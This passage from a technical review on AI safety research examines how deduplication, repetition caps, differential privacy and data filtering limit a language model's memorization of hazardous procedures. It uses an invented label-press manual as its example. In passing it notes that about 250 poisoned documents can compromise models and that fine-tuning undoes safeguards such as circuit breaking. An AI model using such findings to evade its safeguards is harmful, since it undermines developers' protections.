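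A 100-bit string contains about as much information as 15 two-digit settings. If a language model could store that much from one exposure, the only safe cap would be zero. But these models only memorized random strings, whereas a language model trains mostly on text with patterns to learn.

Evidence is mixed on whether language models get better at memorizing as training continues. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, later Pythia checkpoints memorized even shuffled text better than earlier ones, perhaps because training on web addresses and random identifiers improves this ability. Chang and colleagues found no such improvement in OLMo. Each exposure to a fact raised its probability no more at 1.5 trillion tokens of training than at 170 billion, although the increase was larger in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the 1-billion-parameter one. Both findings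 could hold if the improvement comes early and then levels off, since the last of these Pythia checkpoints had seen about 170 billion tokens, roughly where the OLMo comparison begins.

If models do improve this way, a cap that prevents memorization at an early checkpoint may fail later in the same run. This is another reason to test a cap with copies placed at the end of training.

### What differential privacy guarantees

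All of these thresholds come from experiments or simplified theory, and they might not hold for a new model. Differential privacy, the noisy training method that Noor and colleagues tested in fine-tuning, is the only approach covered here that has a formal guarantee.

*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) gives the standard definition. Take two training sets, *D* and *D′*, that differ in a single record. A training method is *ε*-differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible finished models,

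P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ exp(ε) × P(training on D′ gives a model in S).

When *ε* is 2, exp(*ε*) is about 7.4. Suppose the Corvane manual is one record, and an attacker who has a model trained without it would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of guessing all three settings. If the manual is in the training data, that chance can rise to at most 7.4 in 100,000. The model can still learn how label presses work, because thousands of other records describe them.

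The guarantee weakens quickly when the text is repeated. Removing ten copies one at a time takes ten steps, and each step can change the probabilities by a factor of exp(2). For *k* copies, the limit becomes

exp(kε), which for k = 10 and ε = 2 is exp(20) ≈ 5 × 10⁸.

An outsider who examines the model could therefore change their estimate of the odds that the manual was in the training data by a factor of at most about 7 if it appeared once, but by a factor of up to 500 million if it appeared ten times. The limit on the attacker's chance of guessing the settings is 22% with five copies, but it exceeds 100% with six and so no longer rules anything out.

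These are upper limits, and actual leakage can be much lower, as in the experiments by Noor and colleagues. But Kandpal and colleagues warn that exact or near-duplicates can have a large combined effect even under a strong guarantee, and they conclude that developers still need to deduplicate. Even if ten records state the glue temperature in different ways, the guarantee for that temperature is as weak as with ten identical copies.

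A developer could instead treat all the records that contain a procedure as one unit and limit their combined influence. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) studies this approach for cases where one user contributes many records. For a procedure, the developer would first have to find every page that describes it, a difficulty that a cap on facts shares. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* argues that drawing such boundaries around information in ordinary language is very hard and perhaps impossible. Machine-written rewordings are an easier case, and *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025) mentions the option of treating rewritten versions of an example as part of that example.

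In early results, private training seemed to reduce a model's performance only modestly. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) describes a small model trained on text with one inserted secret. Private training kept the model from memorizing the secret, and the best private model's loss was 10% higher than an ordinary model's, although training took 10 to 100 times as long.

Google later applied the method to the whole pretraining of VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters. At its release in 2025, it was the largest open-weight model trained with differential privacy from the start. According to *VaultGemma* (2025), its guarantee for each sequence of 1,024 tokens has an *ε* of at most 2 and a *δ* of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, where *δ* is a small probability added to the right-hand side of the definition.

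Repeated passes over the dataset do not weaken this guarantee, because *ε* is calculated for the whole training run. The run used 100,000 batches of about 518,000 sequences, or some 53 trillion tokens, which is about four times the size of the 13-trillion-token dataset. Repeated sequences within the dataset do weaken the guarantee, because it treats each copy as a separate record. Google sampled documents from its sources at different rates, in most cases fewer than three times but in the worst case seven. For a document sampled seven times, the effective *ε* is 14, and the limit on the change in odds is about 1.2 million-fold. These figures do not include copies of the same text on other websites. The extra probability *δ* also grows with repetition, reaching about 0.8% with ten copies.

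Google ran the 50-token test on about a million of VaultGemma's training samples and detected no memorization, even when it allowed up to 10% of the text to differ. All of the ordinary Gemma models showed some memorization. Finding none in about a million samples suggests a true rate below about 3 in a million. However, Google spread the samples evenly over its sources and did not single out repeated text, so the result provides little evidence about the passages for which the guarantee is weakest.

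VaultGemma also has much less general knowledge than ordinary models. It correctly answered 11.2% of the questions in the TriviaQA test, compared with 39.8% for the similarly sized Gemma 3. Google says VaultGemma's overall performance is similar to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. Some of the gap with Gemma 3 may come from that model's newer design and training methods, since VaultGemma follows the older Gemma 2. But private training suppresses harmless details as well as hazardous ones if only a few records mention them.

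The protection also covers only pretraining, so Noor and colleagues could still extract details they had added to VaultGemma through ordinary fine-tuning.

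## Experiments on dangerous-knowledge domains

No study covered here varies the number of copies of a hazardous text and measures how well a model recalls its details. Researchers have reason to avoid that experiment, since it would mean teaching a model dangerous instructions, and invented manuals can answer most of the same question. Experiments on dangerous subjects instead remove a whole field, or a harmless stand-in for one, from the training data and test what the model still knows about it. They compare zero copies with however many the corpus contained.

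*No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of image generators, is the closest match in design. It varied the share of unsafe images in the training data. Models trained on more unsafe images produced more of them, but models trained on none still produced some. With no unsafe training images, the rate was 9.6% with a safety-trained component for reading prompts, and 23.1% when the training images were real instead of synthetic. An image model can probably assemble an unsafe picture from harmless parts learned separately. The Corvane's belt tension has no such parts, so a model is unlikely to produce arbitrary settings like it without seeing them in training.

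### A deduplicated model that still learned

O'Brien and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether deduplication is enough, although they were testing filtering. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, some with text on dual-use biology and some without it. The company Zyphra had already deduplicated the main web corpus they used, which contained about 410 million documents. The unfiltered model therefore shows what a model can learn about a dangerous field from deduplicated text.

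To measure this, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions. Specialists wrote the questions so that the answers are harmless but indicate whether a model knows the science around biological weapons. The unfiltered model answered 52.8% correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

That score overstates the model's knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and three other models could answer 405 of the questions without seeing the question. On the other 868, the unfiltered model scored 43%. O'Brien and colleagues also ran a fill-in version, in which they didn't show the model the options and checked which of the four answers it assigned the highest probability. It scored 36.3% on the 1,076 questions that suited this format. Guessing would score 25% on average, with a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so the model had clearly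 learned something.

The researchers stopped training their models once scores passed 50% on the full test, so a longer run would probably have taught this model more. OLMo 2 7B, a model of similar size trained on far more text, scored 67% on the full test and 43% on the fill-in version.

Deduplication alone, then, does not keep a model ignorant of a dangerous field. O'Brien and colleagues did not train a model on the same corpus with the duplicates left in, so their experiment does not measure how much deduplication helped. The model also had two advantages on the test. The questions cover facts that many papers state in different words, and deduplication leaves those statements in place. Academic papers also made up 23% of the text in the final 50 billion tokens of training, and models tend to remember late text best. The researchers deliberately used more science than usual in this phase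 so that the unfiltered model would do well on the test.

None of the WMDP-Bio questions asks the model to recite a procedure, so a model could score well without being able to reproduce a single protocol, or score poorly despite having memorized a few.

### Removing the subject

The strictest filter that O'Brien and colleagues used deleted every document containing at least two of 6,178 technical terms. A language model had extracted these terms from about 15,000 papers on the dangerous topics. The filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main corpus and 9.36% of those in the final phase. To keep the length of training the same, the filtered models trained for slightly more than one pass through the remaining documents.

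| Test | Unfiltered model | Strict filter | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full multiple-choice test | 52.8% | 39.9% | 25% |
| Questions that need the question text | 43.2% | 34.7% | 25% |
| Fill-in version | 36.3% | 24.4% | 25% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | varies |

On the fill-in version, the filtered model did no better than guessing. Its remaining advantage on the multiple-choice questions may come from knowledge of ordinary biology and test-taking tricks, which the filter did not target.

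The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject by training them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. After 10,000 steps, the filtered models still resisted this training better than models with safeguards added after pretraining. This test matters less for a single procedure than for a whole field, because anyone who can train a model on the Corvane manual already has the manual.

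A second experiment is more relevant to memorized details. The researchers trained the models further on unrelated Wikipedia text. This quickly undid *circuit breaking*, a safeguard that scrambles a finished model's processing of dangerous topics, so the knowledge must still have been in the model. The filtered models' scores did not change, since they had little stored knowledge to recover.

Filtering did not stop the models from using information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the abstract was included. A model connected to a search engine could work with a procedure that was absent from its training data. The researchers point out that a person with the same search engine could find the procedure without the model's help. But the model might explain a difficult step, and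 no limit on how often the procedure appears in training data would prevent that.

Adding text that contradicts a memorized detail might also weaken it. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the dangerous papers with false information, then added the results to the final phase of training for models with the strict filter. This often raised scores on the test. The researchers suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better. Since the filter had already removed most of the true papers, the experiment doesn't show whether false copies of a manual could outweigh true ones.

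Filtering has worked less well against toxic language and compliance with harmful requests than against scientific knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because such behaviour needs no precise information, whereas scientific knowledge is exact and comes from a small part of the corpus. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. Hazardous details fall between these categories because they are knowledge but very narrow. O'Brien and colleagues' reasoning implies that they should be among the easiest things to remove, if the filter finds them.

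### Pages that the filter misses

A filter that misses some pages limits how often a hazardous detail appears, but the developer doesn't know the limit. If 1,000 pages state the Corvane's glue temperature and the filter misses 2% of them, 20 remain. Over four passes through the data, the model sees the temperature 80 times. The developer therefore still needs to know how many exposures it takes for a model to memorize a detail, which wouldn't matter if the filter caught every page.

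In tests, the term list used by O'Brien and colleagues caught 98% of dangerous documents, and 44% of the documents it flagged were dangerous. The 98% figure is probably too high for web pages, because the test included only web pages that the list had already flagged and so could not count any it had missed. A list of technical terms would catch the Corvane manual but might miss a forum post that reads "I keep the glue on mine at 64". The filtered models' chance-level scores suggest that the missed pages taught them little about the field as a whole, but the models could still have memorized a few details that the questions didn't cover.

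### Steering missed text into removable parameters

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested a method that tolerates missed pages better than deletion does. *Selective gradient masking* reserves a small group of the model's parameters for the dangerous subject and treats text in three ways during training:

1. Text that a classifier confidently labels dangerous changes only the reserved parameters.
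2. Text that it confidently labels safe trains the other parameters, with the reserved ones switched off.
3. Text without a confident label trains the whole model as usual.

After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero. The developer hopes that unlabelled dangerous text will also have changed mostly these parameters, because they already handle the subject best.

To measure how far this works, the researchers trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish, and treated Spanish as the dangerous subject. They hid the labels of some Spanish stories to imitate a filter's mistakes. They also trained ordinary models on the English stories plus various amounts of Spanish, which showed how much Spanish text an ordinary model needs to reach a given level of skill. They define *leakage* as

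leakage = Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need to do equally well / Spanish tokens the classifier missed.

In a test with a 64-million-parameter model, the classifier missed 144 million Spanish tokens, a fifth of the total. After the researchers switched off the reserved parameters, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of about 0.007 (965,000 divided by 144 million). With plain filtering, leakage is 1 by definition, because the model learns from all the missed text in the ordinary way.

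At the same rate, about 150 missed exposures to the Corvane manual would teach the model as much as one ordinary exposure. But a Spanish sentence is easy to recognize even when unlabeled, while a forum post about label printing that mentions one dangerous setting looks like any other forum post. The model might therefore store the setting in its ordinary parameters. Nobody has measured leakage for single facts.

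Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging but covers only very small models. Shilov and colleagues contrast this with the poisoning experiments of Souly and colleagues, where about 250 documents were enough to poison a model of any size tested. If the same holds for dangerous text, a plain filter would have to become more accurate as corpora grow, because the same number of missed documents would be a smaller share of the total.

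The researchers also trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and used the masking method to remove its knowledge of biology, a subject that made up 3.7% of the text. At any given level of general performance, this model knew less biology than one trained without the biology articles. It also knew less than one trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry and the environment. Facts about biology also appear in articles on other subjects, and the masking method apparently caught some of them. The method slowed general learning by about 6%.

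### Filtering words within a page

A document filter must either delete a whole forum thread because of one dangerous sentence or keep the sentence. The experiments in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* avoid this choice by filtering individual tokens. The researchers tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology. They tested two versions, and in both the model does not learn to predict the medical tokens. In one version it still reads them, and in the other it sees a blank marker in their place. On the Corvane page, a good filter of this kind would blank out the settings and keep the advice about wiping the feed tray.

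The researchers trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. They expressed the effect of filtering as a slowdown:

slowdown = computing power used / computing power an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss on medical text.

For the largest model, replacing medical tokens produced a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold, compared with about 30-fold for deleting whole documents. Both slowdowns grew with model size because the unfiltered models improved at medicine faster than the filtered ones.

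The best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens. When the researchers flipped more labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. They could make up for a poor classifier by removing more text, though this also somewhat reduced the model's other knowledge.

A small amount of text can teach a language model a skill. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English documents, but it picked up basic French from short phrases in some of them. The researchers warn that much larger models might learn dangerous skills from a few samples that the filter missed, in which case filtering would stop becoming more effective with model size and start becoming less effective. The slowdown would be a poor way to detect this for hazardous specifics, because it depends on average loss over medical text, and a model that had memorized one dangerous dose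 would have almost the same average as a model that had not.

### Training against the subject

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed documents from the pretraining data and also trained the model against some of them, again using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. They first removed the documents most related to medicine, up to 20% of the corpus. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, to make that text less probable.

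The table shows how much medical text, in millions of tokens, each model needed in further training before it predicted medical papers as well as an unfiltered model.

| Method | 113M parameters | 521M parameters | 1.03B parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering alone | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning after pretraining | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
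| Document filtering with suppression | 0.39 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

Suppression made the largest model about 20 times as hard to retrain as filtering alone did, with little change in its general performance. Even so, the 2.09 million tokens needed to retrain it equal 0.010% of its pretraining data, and Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that this is a small obstacle in absolute terms.

Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models recovered after 0.1 million tokens, while those of O'Brien and colleagues had not recovered after 305 million. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, the attacker's goal was for the model to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one, which it can do partly by learning how such papers are usually written. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the model could answer specialist questions, so their higher figure is probably the better guide to how long it takes to relearn facts.

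Documents that the classifier misses are a problem for suppression too. The model learns from them in ordinary training, and the developer does not train against them. Suppression can counteract them only if its effect spreads from the flagged text to the rest of the subject. It did spread to some extent, since the models also became worse at medical papers and exam questions outside the suppressed set. Glarou and Jaggi did not vary the classifier's accuracy, so nobody knows how many missed documents suppression can offset.

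Some spread is likely for a general skill, because medical texts share vocabulary and ideas, but it is less likely for arbitrary details. For example, making the Corvane manual's sentences improbable might not stop the model from learning "64" from a parts dealer's table. Glarou and Jaggi also found that suppression works much better when combined with filtering. They suspect that a large model trained on unfiltered text could learn the subject despite the suppression, which is another reason to remove as many copies as possible first.

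### One sequence from each group of similar proteins

An experiment with protein models comes closer to comparing one copy with none. A protein language model is trained on chains of amino acids instead of words and learns to fill in hidden ones. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained such models, with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 315 billion tokens each. Their data came from UniRef50, a database that groups proteins with similar sequences, and they used only one representative of each group. This deduplication is stricter than what language-model developers use, since members of a group can differ in up to about half of their amino acids.

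The models learned about viral proteins anyway. The largest unfiltered model predicted how mutations affect viral proteins much better than the smallest, with a correlation between predicted and measured effects that was 0.196 higher. With all viral proteins removed from the training data, the same increase in size raised the correlation by only 0.071. On other proteins, the filtered and unfiltered models improved equally with size.

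Keeping one sequence per group thus preserved most of what the model lost under removal. The reason is probably the same as with the ten Corvane pages. A family of viruses contains many groups, and the model learns something about the others from each representative. A training run can also use the same sequence repeatedly, so the model may see each one more than once.

Maiwald and colleagues also varied how much they removed. The narrowest filter covered only viruses that infect humans and deleted 0.11% of the database, while the widest covered all viruses and similar non-viral proteins and deleted 4.8%. At 650 million parameters, the widest filter removed 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest but raised the model's loss on viral proteins by only 1.6 times as much (0.161 instead of 0.102). The filters mainly affected the protein families they removed. A developer who knows exactly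 which sequences matter can therefore get most of the benefit by deleting very little, at least in this kind of data.

The effect did not last when the researchers trained the models on the missing sequences. Larger models needed more computing time to recover, but even the largest needed less than $80 worth. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of O'Brien and colleagues' retraining runs would cost about $50, and they treat 10,000 steps as enough to undo that filter. O'Brien and colleagues emphasize the cost of the text more, noting that the WMDP data and tests cost over $200,000 to produce. That obstacle hardly exists for protein models, because most viral protein sequences are public, but for a secret or obscure procedure the whole difficulty is finding the text.

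### What developers do

Developers of large models already deduplicate heavily, but mostly for other reasons. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. Removing near-duplicates cut its web data from 111.0 trillion tokens to 52.7 trillion. Scientific and technical pages shrank by 42%, and general English pages by 53%.

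The developers then reintroduced some repetition. They ranked English web pages by quality, kept the best 45%, and repeated these about 1.5 times on average, with the best pages repeated up to about twice. In their tests, this made training roughly 10% more efficient than using all the selected pages equally. Quality rankings tend to favour clear, detailed pages, so a well-written procedure could appear twice in training while a careless one appears once or not at all. Two appearances is still far fewer than the hundreds of copies in the older studies.

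Reflection covers deduplication in its pretraining chapter, and biological, chemical and cyber risks in a separate safety chapter. Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, but users may be able to train this safeguard away because the model is open-weight.

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro shows what removing a subject can do in a commercial model. As Constantin reported, Moonshot took cyberattack material out of the training data, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%. Removal therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over the older model:

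(90.5 − 81) / (90.5 − 33) ≈ 0.17.

Hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming, which the developer wants the model to learn. A strong programmer can work out many attacks without having read about them. The biology models of O'Brien and colleagues lost nearly all of their measured advantage on the fill-in test, perhaps because its questions depend more on facts that a reader can't work out. Arbitrary settings can't be worked out at all, so removal should work better on them than it did on hacking.

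### A cap of one and a cap of zero

Keeping one copy of a page protects against different failures than removing every copy does. Suppose the corpus contains 50 identical pages with the Corvane manual and ten other pages that state the glue temperature in their own words. The model makes four passes over the data. A hazard filter classifies pages by their text alone, so it either removes all 50 identical pages or, with 2% probability, misses them all. It also misses two of the ten reworded pages. The table shows how many times the temperature would appear during training.

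| Treatment | Average exposures | Exposures if the filter misses the manual |
|---|---|---|
| None | 240 | no filter |
| Keep one copy of repeated text | 44 | no filter |
| Hazard filter | 12 | 208 |
| Both | 8 | 12 |

On average, the filter does much better than deduplication, because deduplication leaves all ten reworded pages. Adding deduplication to the filter barely changes the average, but it makes the filter's rare failures far less serious. The filter alone leaves a 2% chance that the model trains on the manual 200 times, enough for many of the models in earlier experiments to memorize it. Deduplication limits the manual to at most four exposures.

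Deduplication also protects against procedures that nobody thought to filter. A hazard filter covers only the subjects on its list, and a developer may learn years later that some other procedure is dangerous. A cap on all repeated text will already have limited how often the model saw that procedure. However, the cap does not remove a dangerous page that appears only once, and the largest models may memorize a page from a single copy.

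Filtering loses more harmless text than deduplication does. In tests by O'Brien and colleagues, more than half of the documents that the strict filter flagged were harmless. Deduplication deletes text that the model can still read elsewhere, although removing too much repetition has its own drawbacks. A developer might therefore accept aggressive filtering for a few subjects, such as the biology of dangerous viruses, and cap repetition for everything else.

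The tools for finding duplicates could also make a filter more accurate. If the Corvane manual appears as a quotation in ten different forum threads, a filter that judges whole pages may catch some threads and miss others. Once it has caught one, a search for the same passage would find the other nine. The procedure would escape only if the filter missed every thread. If it misses each with a probability of 20%, independently of the others, the chance of that is

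0.2¹⁰ ≈ 1 in 10 million.

Real mistakes are less independent than this, since a filter that misses the manual in one thread may miss it in the next. The search would also have to ignore passages that dangerous and harmless pages share, such as cookie notices. But it would need no new classifier, and it would work best on the most widely copied procedures, the ones a model is most likely to memorize.

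## Effects on general competence

A developer can limit repetition across the whole corpus or only in passages that seem hazardous. Deduplicating a web corpus can remove most of its text, while limiting repetition only in hazardous passages would remove a tiny fraction. The experiments below all concern whole corpora or large parts of them, so they provide only indirect evidence about the effects of the narrower approach.

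### Early results on repeated text

Lee and colleagues found no cost to deduplication. They compared their three C4 models by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(average next-token loss).

Deduplication did not make perplexity worse overall, and in some cases lowered it by up to 10%, equivalent to a loss about 0.1 lower. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Removing repeated strings lowered the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text by almost 3 points, even though the model had trained on fewer tokens.

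The deduplicated models did worse on test passages that also occurred in the original training data. The original model had an unfair advantage on these passages because it had already seen them, so the difference isn't a loss of competence. Such overlap can make a model look much better than it is. Transformer-XL, an older model, had a perplexity of 10 on test passages with near-copies in its training data and 24 on the others. Lee and colleagues did not look for harmful effects of deduplication, but they named closed-book question answering, where a model has to answer from memory, as a task that might suffer.

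Repeating a small set of passages many times in training data can substantially worsen a model's overall performance. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained models on 100 billion tokens each. In their main experiment, 90% of the tokens were new text and 10% were repeats of a small set of passages. Repeating 0.1% of the data about 100 times did the most harm to a model with 800 million parameters, raising its loss nearly to that of a model with 340 million parameters. Repeating a larger set a few times did little harm, and so did repeating a smaller set a very large number of times.

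The damage peaked at about the point where the model had memorized the repeated text, and the researchers suspect that storing it used up much of the model's capacity. The ability to copy suffered most. The researchers tested copying with a paragraph from a novel, repeated 11 times in a row, which should make the later repeats easy to predict. When only 3% of the training data was repeated, some models did as badly on this test as normal models a third of their size, although their loss on ordinary text was only slightly worse.

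Repeating everything a few times is much less harmful. For Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, a model with 8.7 billion parameters made four passes over 44 billion tokens. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of a model trained once on 178 billion tokens. From about 400 training runs, they estimated how much new text the repeated text is worth:

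equivalent new tokens = U × [1 + 15 × (1 − exp(−R / 15))],

where *U* is the number of unique tokens and *R* is the number of passes after the first. Four passes are worth 3.7 passes' worth of new text, and 16 are worth 10.5. No number of passes is worth more than 16.

Muennighoff and colleagues also tested deduplication on C4. They removed every document that shared 100 characters with another, which reduced 178 billion tokens to 21 billion, and then trained on the remainder four times. Deduplication did not improve the average score on 19 language tasks. They found filtering more useful on a noisier corpus.

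### When repetition harms and when it helps

Four papers from 2026 help explain why repetition is harmful in some cases and useful in others. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (*Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, 2026) revisited the experiment by Hernandez and colleagues with models of 34 million to 344 million parameters. Repeated text always made up 10% of the training tokens, but it ranged from a large pool of documents repeated a few times to a small pool repeated thousands of times. Loss was highest between these extremes, at 1.0% to 4.2% above that of a model trained without repeats.

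Even a small rise in loss can waste a lot of computing power. The researchers measured this as

compute-equivalent loss = 1 − (compute an unrepeated run needs to reach the same loss / compute used).

Repeating a pool of text during training does the most damage when the pool is small enough to memorize but large enough that memorizing it takes a lot of the model's capacity. A bigger pool teaches the model almost as much as new text would, and a much smaller one takes little capacity to memorize. In standard-length training runs, repetition wasted up to 19% of the smallest model's computing power and up to 33% of the largest model's, whose worst case was a pool of about 4.5 million tokens repeated some 155 times.

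The most harmful number of repeats fell almost in proportion as model size increased. If the trend continued, the number would be about eight for a model with 7 billion parameters and less than one for a model with 70 billion. A number below one is impossible, so the trend must fail at some size, and Chudnovsky and colleagues advise against using it to make exact predictions for very large models.

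Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, repeated whole datasets up to 16 times. In the formula from Muennighoff and colleagues, repeated text can become useless but never harmful. Lovelace and colleagues found that this underestimates the loss after many passes, and they add a penalty instead. Its simplest version is

extra loss = P × R × (N / U),

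where *N* is the number of parameters and *P* is a constant that they fit to the results. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 500 million unique tokens, *N*/*U* is 2. For one with 7 billion parameters and 10 trillion unique tokens, it is 0.0007, so an extra pass over the whole corpus should do almost no harm. The penalty also depends on the training settings. Lovelace and colleagues reduced it by about 70% by using ten times the usual *weight decay*, a setting that pulls a model's parameters towards zero during training.

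Developers often repeat only their best specialist text. In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) mixed web text with a collection from one field and repeated that collection one to seven times. Loss on unseen text from the same field was lowest with 5 or 6 passes for mathematics, 4 or 5 for code, and 3 or 4 for Wikipedia and medicine.

Li and colleagues explain the best number of passes as a balance between learning the field's general patterns and learning the accidental details of particular texts. Each pass teaches the model some of both, but after a few passes it has learned most of the patterns and gains mainly details. One such detail is the Corvane's belt tension, which doesn't help a model predict the manual of a different press.

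A limit of about five exposures would therefore do little harm to performance in these fields, at least as measured by average loss. It might also prevent most recitation in a mid-sized model, since Hubble's 8-billion-parameter model began to recite Wikipedia passages only when the training data contained 16 copies. But larger models memorize from fewer copies, and a limit that suits medical text in general could still be too loose for a hazardous setting.

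Fine-tuning can benefit from far more repetition. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained models on long worked solutions for the same number of steps. Olmo 3 7B scored 12 to 26 percentage points higher on mathematics and science tests after 128 passes over 400 examples than after one pass over 51,200. Gains levelled off once the model had completely memorized the examples. But the average score of a smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, peaked at 29% after 8 passes and fell to 12% after 128.

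Part of the benefit came from the model learning to finish its answers. After one pass, Olmo 3 completed only 24% of its answers within the length limit, compared with 89% after 32 passes. Examples with wrong final answers worked about as well as correct ones, which suggests that the model was learning how to carry out a long solution rather than the facts in it. A general cap on repetition would interfere with this kind of training. But the model would almost certainly memorize a hazardous procedure if one were among the 400 examples, so the developer should check them first, and there are few enough for a person to read them all.

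### The case against removing every duplicate

Penedo and colleagues found that deduplicating each of the 96 FineWeb snapshots separately produced better models than deduplicating them all together, although they had expected the opposite. To deduplicate them together, they started with the newest snapshot and worked backwards, removing from each older one whatever a newer one already contained. This removed up to 90% of the text in the oldest snapshots. Models trained on the remaining text scored little better than models trained without any deduplication.

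To find out why, they trained one model on the text they had kept from a 2013 snapshot and another on the text they had removed from it, which they first deduplicated separately. The removed text produced the better model. The kept text contained more advertisements, lists of keywords and badly formatted pages. A likely reason is that good pages tend to stay online, so they appear in later snapshots too. If a developer keeps one copy of everything, a useful page that stayed online for ten years appears in the training data only as often as a spam page that lasted a month.

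Penedo and colleagues suspect that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing clusters of hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing duplicates from clusters of fewer than about 100 can make a model worse. Hazardous procedures that spread from forum to forum probably form these smaller clusters, so a team focused on quality might prefer to keep the copies that a safety team would most want to delete.

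The experiment is weaker evidence about repetition itself. Each model trained on only 350 billion tokens. When the snapshots were deduplicated separately, those tokens were sampled from a corpus of 20 trillion, so a page with 100 copies in the corpus would appear fewer than twice in the sample, on average. A model trained on all 20 trillion tokens would see far more repeats, so the result mainly shows which pages are worth including.

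*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* reports that MinHash with far fewer hashes removed fewer duplicates and produced worse models. *DataComp-LM* (2024), however, reports that many near-duplicates remained in its best dataset without apparent harm. It suggests that either only large amounts of duplication are harmful or aggressive deduplication removes many good documents.

Some developers now treat duplication as a sign of quality. For *FineWeb2*, a corpus covering more than 1,000 languages, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) kept one document from each group of near-duplicates and recorded the group's size. They then repeated documents according to group size and signs of quality, a step they call *rehydration*. In tests on nine languages, this improved models even where deduplication had done little.

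Rehydration could increase a model's exposure to a well-written hazardous procedure that many people had copied. To help prevent this, a developer could use the recorded counts to check the most widely copied pages for hazards first, then keep only a single copy of any flagged page while repeating the harmless ones as planned.

### Setting the number of copies by frequency and length

Wang and colleagues published a compromise in August 2026. For each piece of text, usually a sentence or line, with *C* copies in the corpus and a length of *L* characters, their method keeps

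1 + [C × 0.97ᶜ⁻¹ − 1] × max(0, 1 − L / 512)

copies, rounded up. The part in square brackets reduces very frequent text most. The last part reduces long text more than short text, because long repeats are more likely to be templates or wholesale copying. The table shows what the formula gives for two lengths. The number that remains can be higher, because the method leaves a short repeat in place if deleting it would break up a document.

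| Copies in the corpus | Kept if 100 characters long | Kept if 400 characters long |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 7 | 3 |
| 33 | 11 | 4 |
| 100 | 5 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 |

The Corvane procedure is about 400 characters long, but the sentence with the three settings is just over 100. Since the method counts each sentence separately, it would keep about seven of ten copies of that sentence. Keeping that many is reasonable for ordinary text, but it does little to prevent memorization of a procedure that only a few sites have copied.

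Wang and colleagues compared their method with simpler ones by training 30-billion-parameter models on 295 billion tokens each. These are some of the scores, in percent. Natural Questions and TriviaQA are closed-book tests, and MMLU is multiple-choice.

| Treatment of FineWeb-Edu | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | MMLU | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further deduplication | 25.9 | 78.8 | 58.7 | 51.9 |
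| MinHash only | 27.7 | 77.9 | 57.7 | 51.5 |
| MinHash, then suffix array | 28.7 | 78.1 | 60.0 | 52.8 |
| MinHash, then one copy of each piece | 24.3 | 77.4 | 60.2 | 52.1 |
| MinHash, then the new method | 28.1 | 78.9 | 59.4 | 52.9 |

Keeping one copy of each piece gave the lowest scores on both closed-book tests, but raised the MMLU score and the overall average above those of the original corpus. A developer who looked only at the average would conclude that strict deduplication had helped, even though the model may have lost some factual knowledge. Lee and colleagues had left this kind of drawback for others to study.

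The differences are small, and chance could explain some of them. The loss of distinct facts may also contribute, because the program ignores numbers when it compares sentences and so deletes facts that differ only in a number. To isolate the effect of repetition, the researchers would need to rerun the test with numbers included in the comparison.

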